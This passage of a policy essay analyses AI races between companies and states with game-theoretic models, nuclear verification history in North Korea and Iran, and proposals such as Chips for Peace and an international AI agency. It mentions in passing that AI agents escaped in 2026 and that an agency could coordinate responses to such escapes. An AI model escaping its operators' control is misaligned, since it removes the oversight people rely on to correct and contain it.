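If racing is safe, A does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Proof of the rival's good faith does not help, because A gains by racing even when it is certain that the rival has stopped. Only a penalty or a reward would change its choice.

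With a 10 per cent chance of disaster, A prefers mutual restraint (3) to racing alone (2), so it would stop if it were sure of its rival. This is an assurance game. But A will still race if it expects the rival to, because it faces the danger either way and would also fall behind. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, A should hold back when

3p − 0.7(1 − p) > 2p + 0.2(1 − p)

which means *p* must be above about 47 per cent. Here inspections can end the race simply by giving each country enough confidence in the other.

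With these values, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game once the chance of disaster passes 5 per cent. Two governments that value everything else alike will therefore want different things from a negotiation if one puts the chance at 1 per cent and the other at 20 per cent. Agreeing on how dangerous AI is may matter as much as agreeing on how to inspect it.

### How likely detection has to be

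Where a country would gain by cheating, inspectors have to make cheating a bad bet. Let compliance be worth zero, an undetected breach gain G and a detected breach lose L. If the chance of detection is *d*, a breach is worth (1 − d)G − dL on average. Compliance pays when that is less than zero, or

d > G ÷ (G + L)

To deter cheating, the chance of detection has to be above 50 per cent if the gain equals the loss from being caught, and above 90 per cent if the gain is nine times the loss. A much lower chance might deter a company that would lose its licence over a small commercial advantage, but a government that expects lasting military dominance and fears only sanctions could require a chance close to 90 per cent.

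This formula leaves out several things. A country caught after its forbidden model is finished may suffer the penalty but keep the gain. Other governments may not impose the penalty at all, or may impose it after a false alarm. Inspectors might also carry away secrets. In Coe and Vaynman's model, much lower chances of detection were enough, partly because inspectors had a new chance to catch a violation every month.

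Most importantly, suspicion makes an agreement harder to enforce even when nobody has cheated. Compliance is worth zero only if the rival complies too. If a party fears that its rival will cheat, it may value compliance at −*c*. The chance of detection needed to deter it from cheating then rises to (G + c) ÷ (G + L), where G is the gain from undetected cheating and L is the loss from being caught. With G and L both at 10 and *c* at 4, the required chance rises from 50 to 70 per cent.

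### When information and safety work raise the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing AI teams would give up to win. Each team has a random level of capability between zero and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. "Enmity", *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, the team does not care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

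If none of the *n* teams knows how capable anyone is, including itself, they settle on

s = μ ÷ (en)

or complete safety if this comes to 1 or more. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A higher μ increases it, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. The table gives the chance of disaster for μ = 1.5, calculated from the formulas in the paper.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
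|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

Information makes the race more dangerous because teams cut corners when they learn that they are behind or that a rival is close. This counts against Bohr's expectation that openness would calm an arms race. But Armstrong and colleagues' model covers only information about capability, and it includes no verifiable agreements and no way for one team to reward another's restraint. The effect of openness also depends on how the winner emerges. Where a small lead rarely decides the race, teams may compete less if they learn that they are far apart in capability. Inspectors could avoid much of the problem by reporting only whether a country had kept to a limit, not how good its models were.

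Safety research can also backfire. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a dangerous technology over time. In each round, a state can wait or deploy a version of it. A more powerful version is more likely to win but more likely to cause a disaster that harms both. In one example with fairly low enmity, both states deploy the most powerful version they can build if the chance of disaster per attempt is below about 17 per cent. Above about 20 per cent, neither does so until it has fully mastered the technology. Research that cut the chance from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore prompt both states to take a risk they had been avoiding. Further safety improvements would then reduce the danger.

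Researchers still have reason to work on safety. When enmity is high, states deploy risky versions anyway, so making those versions safer is more likely to help. Stafford and colleagues also assume that states know the risk and respond to it rationally. A government that underestimates the danger may already be deploying a version with a 21 per cent chance of disaster, in which case safety research helps from the start.

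They also find that the most dangerous competitor can be one that is behind but still has a chance. If enmity is high, such a state gambles on technology it does not yet understand, though it might be more careful if it caught up. A state too far behind to win even by gambling tends to wait. American chip controls could therefore make China more cautious or more reckless, depending on how far behind they leave it and how much it fears losing.

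An experiment gives some support to the idea that falling behind encourages recklessness. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports on 338 people who played an AI race in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent in different versions of the game. Players chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum risk was 60 per cent as when it was 90 per cent, and their general taste for risk did not predict their choices. They were more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so, and players who were behind chose it more often than players who were ahead.

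Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to test the effects of risk and looked at rivalry only after finding no such effects, so their result on rivalry needs to be replicated. The setback in their experiment also hurt only the player who had taken the risk. A disaster that harmed both players might have made them more careful, or less careful if they expected their opponent to cause it anyway.

### Competition between companies

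A government can end a race between companies in its territory by holding them all to the same rule. Suppose a safety test takes a month. A company that runs it voluntarily may lose customers to a competitor that skips it, but a law requiring every company to run the test removes that disadvantage. The government can also apply its rules to foreign models sold in its market, as the EU does.

Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, warn that private AI companies may give too little weight to national interests as they compete for first place. Delay is also expensive. In January 2025 President Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure by OpenAI and its partners. If investors had spent that amount and expected a 10 per cent annual return, a one-year delay would cost them about $50 billion. Companies have little reason to pause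 alone when their lead looks fragile. NIPP, an American defence policy institute, notes that Nvidia lost roughly $589 billion in market value in a single day that same month, after DeepSeek released a model reportedly trained for under $6 million.

*UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, November 2026) reported that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX had urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press ahead. Nvidia sells chips to most of the competitors, so it would lose sales if they all slowed down together. The executives who want a slowdown have mostly not stopped on their own. They would behave this way in an assurance game, but also if they supported a slowdown only as long as it required no sacrifice from them. Baruch's team similarly backed international control on terms that required no real American compromise,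 and gave up on it when the Soviet Union refused those terms. Accepting a limit while they were ahead would be a better test of the executives' commitment. OpenAI's proposal for common limits based on perplexity does not yet provide that test, because it does not set the first limit.

### Competition between the United States and China

No authority can enforce the same rule on both the United States and China. The White House Accord, for instance, covers only companies that agreed to it with the American government. Opponents of stricter rules can therefore argue that American regulation would let China win the race.

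American politicians and executives often describe AI as a contest that one country will win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg's call for measures that "slow geopolitical rivals". In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a project to build human-level AI, modeled on the Manhattan Project.

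According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the case for racing to develop AI without safety rules rests on the belief that doing so makes a country more secure. This belief draws on an old theory that war is unlikely when one side is clearly superior, because the stronger side doesn't need to fight and the weaker side would be foolish to. Rendall and colleagues reply that the United States might lose the race, that fear of losing could start a war, and that the winner might be unable to control the AI. The theory also does little to account for the period before either side is clearly superior, when a country that expects to fall behind has the most reason to act.

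Specialists disagree about how much a country would gain by winning the race to artificial general intelligence. In Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make relations between the powers more stable. James Fearon, another contributor, thinks countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. If he is right, the winner would gain less than it hoped and the loser could still defend itself, which would make restraint easier for both.

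Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. NIPP is more suspicious and thinks Beijing uses the language of cooperation to build institutions whose rules it would set. The Soviet Union suspected much the same of the Baruch Plan. Even when the motives behind such an offer are unclear, one can test it by asking whether each country would give up something comparable at each stage.

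In late 2024 President Biden and Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear launch, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. The promise required little of either leader, since neither was likely to want to hand over that decision, and it did not limit how powerful either country's AI could become. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Guterres asked UN members to set up a framework with independent oversight of AI risks by 2027.

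### Competition for data

Advertisers collect data because a company that knows more about people can bid more for advertising space than one that knows less. Suppose a shop makes $50 on each sale, and one in 1,000 people who see its advertisement buy something. If tracking raises that to two in 1,000, each showing of the advertisement is worth 10 cents to the shop instead of 5, so it can pay more for the space than a rival that does not track. Once every shop tracks people, competition pushes up the price of advertising, and much of the gain goes to the websites and platforms that sell it.

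A rule that binds all competitors can keep competition from undermining restraint. In 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Meta expected the rule to reduce its 2022 sales by about $10 billion, but no app could gain an advantage by openly ignoring it. The rule's weakness was that it was written by Apple, a private company with its own advertising business.

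Many AI developers can copy the same web page, so they gain an advantage over one another mainly from data that others cannot get, such as exclusive licences for archives and records of how their own customers use a model. Customers who correct a model's mistakes help its developer improve it, which attracts more customers. A privacy law could restrict how every developer in a market uses these records, but companies that had already used them to improve their models would keep their lead.

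Intelligence agencies are the hardest to restrain, because each fears that a foreign agency will know something it does not. Auditors are unlikely to find a secret copy of a database, so *d* in the detection formula is close to zero and even a severe penalty would deter very little. If L were nine times G, auditors would still need to catch more than one breach in ten.

But a country can benefit from reducing the data its companies hold without waiting for a treaty or for its rivals to do the same. Foreign spies cannot steal records that a credit bureau has deleted, and the theft from Equifax shows how much they can take from one company. By contrast, a government that stops training AI does not protect itself from a rival's models.

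### What could make rivals hold back

Fear of an accident gives even enemies a common interest, but it has not always been enough to produce restraint. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. His calculations were flawed, but according to Stafford and colleagues, physicists kept worrying about a catastrophe until the first test in July 1945. They had feared a German bomb, yet they went ahead with the test even though Germany had surrendered two months earlier. The escapes of AI agents in 2026 may have made the danger more vivid to governments, but they could also make a government more anxious to have the most powerful agents first.

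Rivals can remove the risk of stopping alone by agreeing that a limit takes effect only when all of them have accepted it. In the table's assurance game, this condition would spare country A the −0.7 outcome at the start, but A would still need inspections to show that its rival had not resumed. The condition would not restrain a government that wants to race whatever others do, and it would give the last country to join a great deal of bargaining power.

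The leading country could also persuade a weaker competitor to give up one kind of technology by sharing other discoveries in return. Stafford and Trager (2022) model such a pact, which resembles the NPT, in *The IAEA Solution*. It needs no outside enforcer as long as both sides gain more by keeping the pact than by breaking it. When the prize for winning is high, the pact works only if the gap between the two countries is neither very small nor very large. China may be too close to the United States in AI to agree to abstain.

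Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) instead propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states deter bids for dominance by threatening sabotage, perhaps by cyberattack at first and in the extreme by bombing data centres. The approach is attractive because it needs no treaty or trust, and because data centres are large and hard to protect. Rivals would also have a reason to accept inspections, which could show that their projects were not bids for dominance.

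The main difficulty is knowing when to attack. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation for an attack that everyone can see, whereas sabotage would have to come before the rival succeeded. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that estimates of its capabilities are often wrong. If a government thinks a rival's dominance would be ten times as harmful to it as attacking would be, it should attack once it puts the chance of that dominance above 10 per cent. If its estimates are right, nearly nine in ten of the projects it attacks at that threshold would never have produced dominance, and any of those attacks could start a war. If it waits until it is almost certain, it may be too late to stop the rival.

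The threat of retaliation could also deter sabotage. Baum and colleagues (2022), according to Hatz, suggest that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each promised to retaliate against attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. But a government that deterred such attacks could keep racing to develop AI without fearing sabotage.

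## An international agency and its power to enforce

The seventh premise of the nuclear comparison is that someone can penalise a country that breaks an AI agreement, and the penalty has to be something short of bombing its data centres. The nuclear system relies on the UN Security Council to penalise violations, but the United States and China could each veto a penalty against itself.

### From a suspicion to the Security Council

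If IAEA inspectors find something that does not match a state's declaration, they ask for an explanation, then for documents or access. When ordinary visits cannot settle the matter, the agency can request a special inspection of other places, but it cannot force entry. It has requested special inspections only twice, in Romania in 1992, at the new government's invitation, and in North Korea in 1993.

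If the state still does not cooperate, the director general reports to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. The board can find the state in non-compliance, tell it to correct the violation, and report it to the Security Council and the General Assembly. The agency's own penalties are mild. It can stop technical assistance, ask for the return of material and equipment it supplied, and suspend the state's membership rights.

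The Security Council can order sanctions that bind every UN member, and it can authorise force. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes. It fails if any of the five permanent members votes against it (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026). Those five are also the countries that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states.

### North Korea

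North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, after the Soviet Union offered it power reactors if it joined, but it did not accept inspections until 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Inspectors took samples and dated them. Plutonium from a reactor contains some plutonium-241, which decays into americium at a known rate, so the amount of americium shows how long ago the plutonium was separated. The samples pointed to several separations over three years, so North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it admitted.

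In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two places where American satellite images suggested that North Korea had hidden nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in March it gave notice that it would leave the NPT. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council in April. The Council asked the country to reconsider leaving but imposed no penalty.

A bargain with the United States achieved more. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium plants under IAEA monitoring in exchange for fuel oil and two new power reactors. The freeze lasted eight years but collapsed after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and left the treaty a month later. The board referred the case to the Security Council again, but the Council imposed no sanctions until North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006, the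 first of its six tests.

Inspectors caught North Korea's false plutonium declaration within months of their first visit, but they did much worse at detecting enrichment. Outsiders first saw a North Korean enrichment plant in 2010, when the government showed one to American visitors. The first sanctions came more than 13 years after the first report, and by then North Korea had the bomb.

North Korea also benefited from the NPT's exit clause, which lets a country leave on three months' notice after using the treaty to acquire technology. A similar clause in an AI agreement would give rivals little time to respond. A developer with 100,000 chips could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP within a month of its government leaving the agreement.

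### Iran before the attacks

Informants exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and IAEA inspectors then confirmed it. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. When Iran refused to stop enriching uranium, the Council imposed sanctions, and Russia and China voted for them. Wasil credits the sanctions with starting the negotiations that led to the 2015 nuclear agreement. Iran accepted tight limits and extensive inspections, and the other parties lifted sanctions in return.

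The negotiators also found a way around the veto. If one of the parties complained that Iran had seriously broken the agreement, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member's veto would therefore restore the sanctions instead of blocking them. An AI agreement could use the same mechanism if its members first agreed on penalties to suspend.

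The nuclear agreement with Iran depended on American politics as well as Iranian conduct. The United States left it in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, and Iran later began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, above the agreed limit of 3.67 per cent. Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions in 2025.

### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA board found Iran in non-compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later joined the 12-day campaign. Iran had just told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian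 enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be running. They also caused the IAEA to lose track of Iran's enriched uranium. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent before the attacks. That contains about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. By mid-November 2026 the IAEA had gone 17 months without checking the stock, far beyond its one-month detection target, and it told its members that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted material.

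Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in late June 2025. It has since admitted inspectors to some undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power plant, but to none of the bombed ones. The United States has been at war with Iran since 28 February 2026. In Dunya News' *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026), Iranian officials ask whether inspecting the bombed sites would serve any purpose except to gather intelligence for another attack. They point to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on the nuclear programme. The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that inspectors have long been ready to return and face no technical obstacle.

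Iran's fear is reasonable, since an inspection report would show its enemies what had survived. But a government that was hiding uranium would also refuse inspections, so outsiders cannot tell from a refusal whether Iran is hiding any. They faced the same problem with Iraq in the 1990s.

On 9 September 2026 the board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China opposed the report. Eight days later those two countries vetoed an American proposal to keep a panel of experts monitoring the restored sanctions. Eleven members voted for it, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*. Russia argued that the Council's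 business with Iran had ended in October 2025, when the resolution behind the nuclear agreement expired. Reversing the veto had restored the sanctions but could not make Russia and China help apply them.

Detection in Iran has been fairly good whenever inspectors had access. They found uranium traces at several undeclared sites, for example, and spent years pressing Iran to explain them. Enforcement worked best between 2006 and 2015, when the five permanent members of the UN Security Council agreed. Daniel Poneman, a former US deputy energy secretary, said at the Council on Foreign Relations in April 2026 that the Security Council had passed no comparable sanctions resolution since 2017. Grossi replied that the old consensus was gone, perhaps for a long time, and that he expected the Security Council to act case by case.

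Even in its successful period, enforcement against Iran would have been too slow for AI. More than four years passed between the exposure of Iran's programme and the first UN sanctions. If training methods kept improving at the rate Epoch AI estimated, a model that took 10,000 chips to train would take about 160 four years later.

The bombing was much faster, but it left the uranium unaccounted for. An attack on a data centre could have a similar result, because it would destroy the chips but copies of the model weights might survive in another building or country.

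### Why most states joined

Most members of the NPT have never needed punishing because they expected to gain more from the treaty than from a bomb. North Korea and Iran are exceptions. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

Countries accepted safeguards partly to get access to technology. A country that accepted them could buy reactors and fuel and send its engineers abroad for training. Suppliers could also use that trade as pressure. In 1992 the main exporters agreed that a country without nuclear weapons could buy their reactors and fuel only if it accepted safeguards on all its nuclear activities. A government that refused then had to build much of its nuclear industry alone.

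An ally's protection often mattered more. South Korea cancelled the purchase of a French plutonium separation plant in 1976 after the United States, whose troops helped defend it, threatened to reconsider the whole relationship. Promises not backed by troops have a worse record. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022.

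### Chips for Peace

Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes an AI version of this bargain. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology, which led to the IAEA. Under the plan, the United States and its allies would regulate their own leading AI developers, share the benefits of safe AI with other countries, and use export controls to stop outsiders from undercutting the rules.

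The plan has one clear advantage over the nuclear system it is based on, because members could share AI without giving away the means to make it. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. A country that uses an AI model over the internet receives neither the chips nor the weights, and the supplier can end its access within minutes. The club would not need the Security Council's permission to cut off access.

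That penalty would deter only a country with no good alternative. Many capable models are free to download, and the best of these are Chinese. A government that lost access to American models could run one of these on its own computers. The closer downloadable models are to the leading ones, the less a member would lose by breaking the rules.

Potential members would also have to trust the supplier. If a country's hospitals or tax office came to depend on American AI, Washington would have leverage over that country. After Washington's reversals on chip exports, a cautious government might want its own chips as insurance. Security guarantees are even harder to copy. The club could promise help against AI-assisted cyberattacks, but it could protect a member from a military threat only if a powerful ally was willing to fight.

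Critics of the NPT say it made an unequal order permanent. India never joined, and in 1998 the Indian politician Jaswant Singh called it "nuclear apartheid". Ten years later the supplier countries exempted India from their main export condition, although it had kept its bombs. Governments that had given up nuclear weapons in return for access to nuclear trade could see that India now had both the weapons and the access.

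The complaint applies with some force to *Chips for Peace*. Its founding countries would keep the chips, the leading companies and the power to decide who counted as safe, while other countries would receive services. Supporters can answer that very few countries could train a leading model anyway, and that a guaranteed share of the benefits is better than whatever companies choose to sell them. This is a fair answer to a country with no AI industry, but a poor one to China, India or any other country that expects to build its own.

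Applying the same cap on training to everyone would remove part of the objection. But American companies would keep the models they had already trained, so newcomers might still see the cap as a way of protecting the leaders. Founders could reduce the inequality by giving other members a vote on the safety rules and a contractual right to computing time, which they would lose only if an independent body found them in breach.

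### What UN leaders and former officials want

Guterres wants a framework for AI risks within a year. In Barbados, he suggested that governments could start by agreeing on shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for independent oversight, according to an Al Jazeera report republished in Grenada Chronicle's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries also needed common methods to verify risks. His term ends in December, so his successor would have to finish the work.

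The UN already has two bodies that could help, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, where the panel published its preliminary report. Every country can speak in the dialogue and draw on the panel's evidence, but neither body can inspect a data centre. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants states to increase AI regulation and calls voluntary self-regulation by AI companies "nowhere near sufficient" (Global Issues, *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’*, 2026).

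Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who headed the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) from 2010 to 2018, appeal to earlier successes in governing global risks. The OPCW's history gives them some support, since by 2023 its inspectors had verified the destruction of every chemical weapons stockpile that its members had declared.

The OPCW has had trouble with members that cheat. It suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021 for breaking the chemical weapons treaty, but in the Security Council Russia protected Syria from tougher measures. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russia itself had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Wasil notes that the OPCW opened no official investigation, even though its rules allow inspections at 12 hours' notice.

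A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat nominated by Tonga for UN secretary-general, wants AI regulated like nuclear weapons. Lrytas reported that in September 2026 she acknowledged the Security Council was paralysed but did not commit to changing which countries hold a veto. She thought the secretary-general could step in when the Council was stuck, and she stressed her friendship with President Trump.

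Grossi, another candidate and a sceptic of "AI governance", told RIA Novosti in July that he wanted common criteria. His model for dealing with AI companies is the IAEA's work with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation. The comparison is imperfect because the Russian government owns Rosatom and has treaty obligations to the IAEA. No government has yet accepted similar obligations for OpenAI or Anthropic.

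Grossi's work in Ukraine is some evidence that an official without enforcement powers can still be useful. After Russian troops seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in 2022, he negotiated a permanent IAEA presence there. Russia and Ukraine would not sign a document together, so he announced a few rules himself at the Security Council and asked both countries to stay silent. The main rule was that nobody should fire at the plant or from it. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that he had also arranged five local ceasefires for repairs to the plant's power lines, though drone attacks continued.

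This worked because neither side wanted a radiation accident. Rival governments might similarly let a neutral official help if a group of AI agents escaped, since the agents could harm both. They would have much less reason to listen if the official asked them to give up a lead in AI.

### Four designs and their power over companies

Treaties bind governments, but private companies own most of the leading chips and models. Any international agency would therefore depend on national laws that made companies cooperate.

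| Design | Main means of enforcement | Authority over companies |
|---|---|---|
| One worldwide agency | Inspections and public findings, with penalties left to governments | National laws that admit foreign inspectors to private data centres |
| Club of chip-making states | Refusing to sell chips and the machines that make them | Export licences and a duty to track chips after sale |
| US–China agreement | Each country's threat to resume what it had stopped | Laws in both countries that make developers and cloud companies keep and hand over records |
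| Separate bodies for safety, verification and data | Licences and fines at home, chip inspections between states | Power to stop a release, inspect chips and order the deletion of data |

A single agency would have the widest membership and probably the most trust among countries without an AI industry. It would also take the longest to set up, and its most powerful members might exempt themselves. When the United States joined the chemical weapons treaty, Congress required inspectors to get a warrant if a company refused them entry, and allowed the president to block an inspection on national security grounds. An AI agency could begin with work that doesn't require inspections. Wasil notes that the IAEA runs an emergency centre that passes on warnings and requests for help after a nuclear accident, and an AI agency could do the same when AI agents escape.

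A more ambitious version would put the most dangerous research in one international laboratory and ban it everywhere else. Wasil traces this idea to Ian Hogarth, who chaired the UK's AI Safety Institute, and says Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has supported something similar. Inspectors would still have to look for secret projects elsewhere. Wasil does not expect the arrangement to last forever, but thinks it would succeed if it held long enough for researchers to learn how to control very advanced AI.

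The chip-making states could act soonest. The United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea already license exports, so they could, without creating a new agency, require Nvidia, ASML, TSMC and the memory makers to track their products. But they could not control the chips that China makes for itself, and they would have to restrain their own developers as well as their customers.

An agreement between the United States and China would cover the two countries that matter most. It would not need the Security Council to enforce it, because each country could respond to a breach by resuming its own training. That threat works only while the two are fairly evenly matched, since a country with a long lead would lose less if the other resumed. The two governments would also need help from the chip-making states to stop developers from moving to a third country.

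Separate bodies could each have the members their task requires. National regulators could judge whether a model was safe to release, a small group of states could count one another's chips, and data protection authorities could go on supervising personal data. Data protection authorities already have power across borders. In 2023, Ireland's regulator did not want to fine Meta for sending Europeans' data to the United States, but the board that coordinates European data regulators overruled it, and Meta was fined €1.2 billion. The board could do this because EU law binds the regulators and the courts enforce it, whereas no court has similar authority over the United States and China.

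With separate bodies, an incident can go unhandled because no single body is responsible for all of it. If someone stole the weights of a model trained on medical records, the safety regulator, the chip inspectors and the data authority might each hold part of the evidence. They would need a duty to share it, with limits that kept foreign inspectors from seeing patients' records.

All four designs would require new law in the United States. The White House Accord is voluntary, and export controls do not limit what American developers train at home. A president could promise China that no American company would exceed a limit, but without an act of Congress the government would have little power to stop one from doing so.
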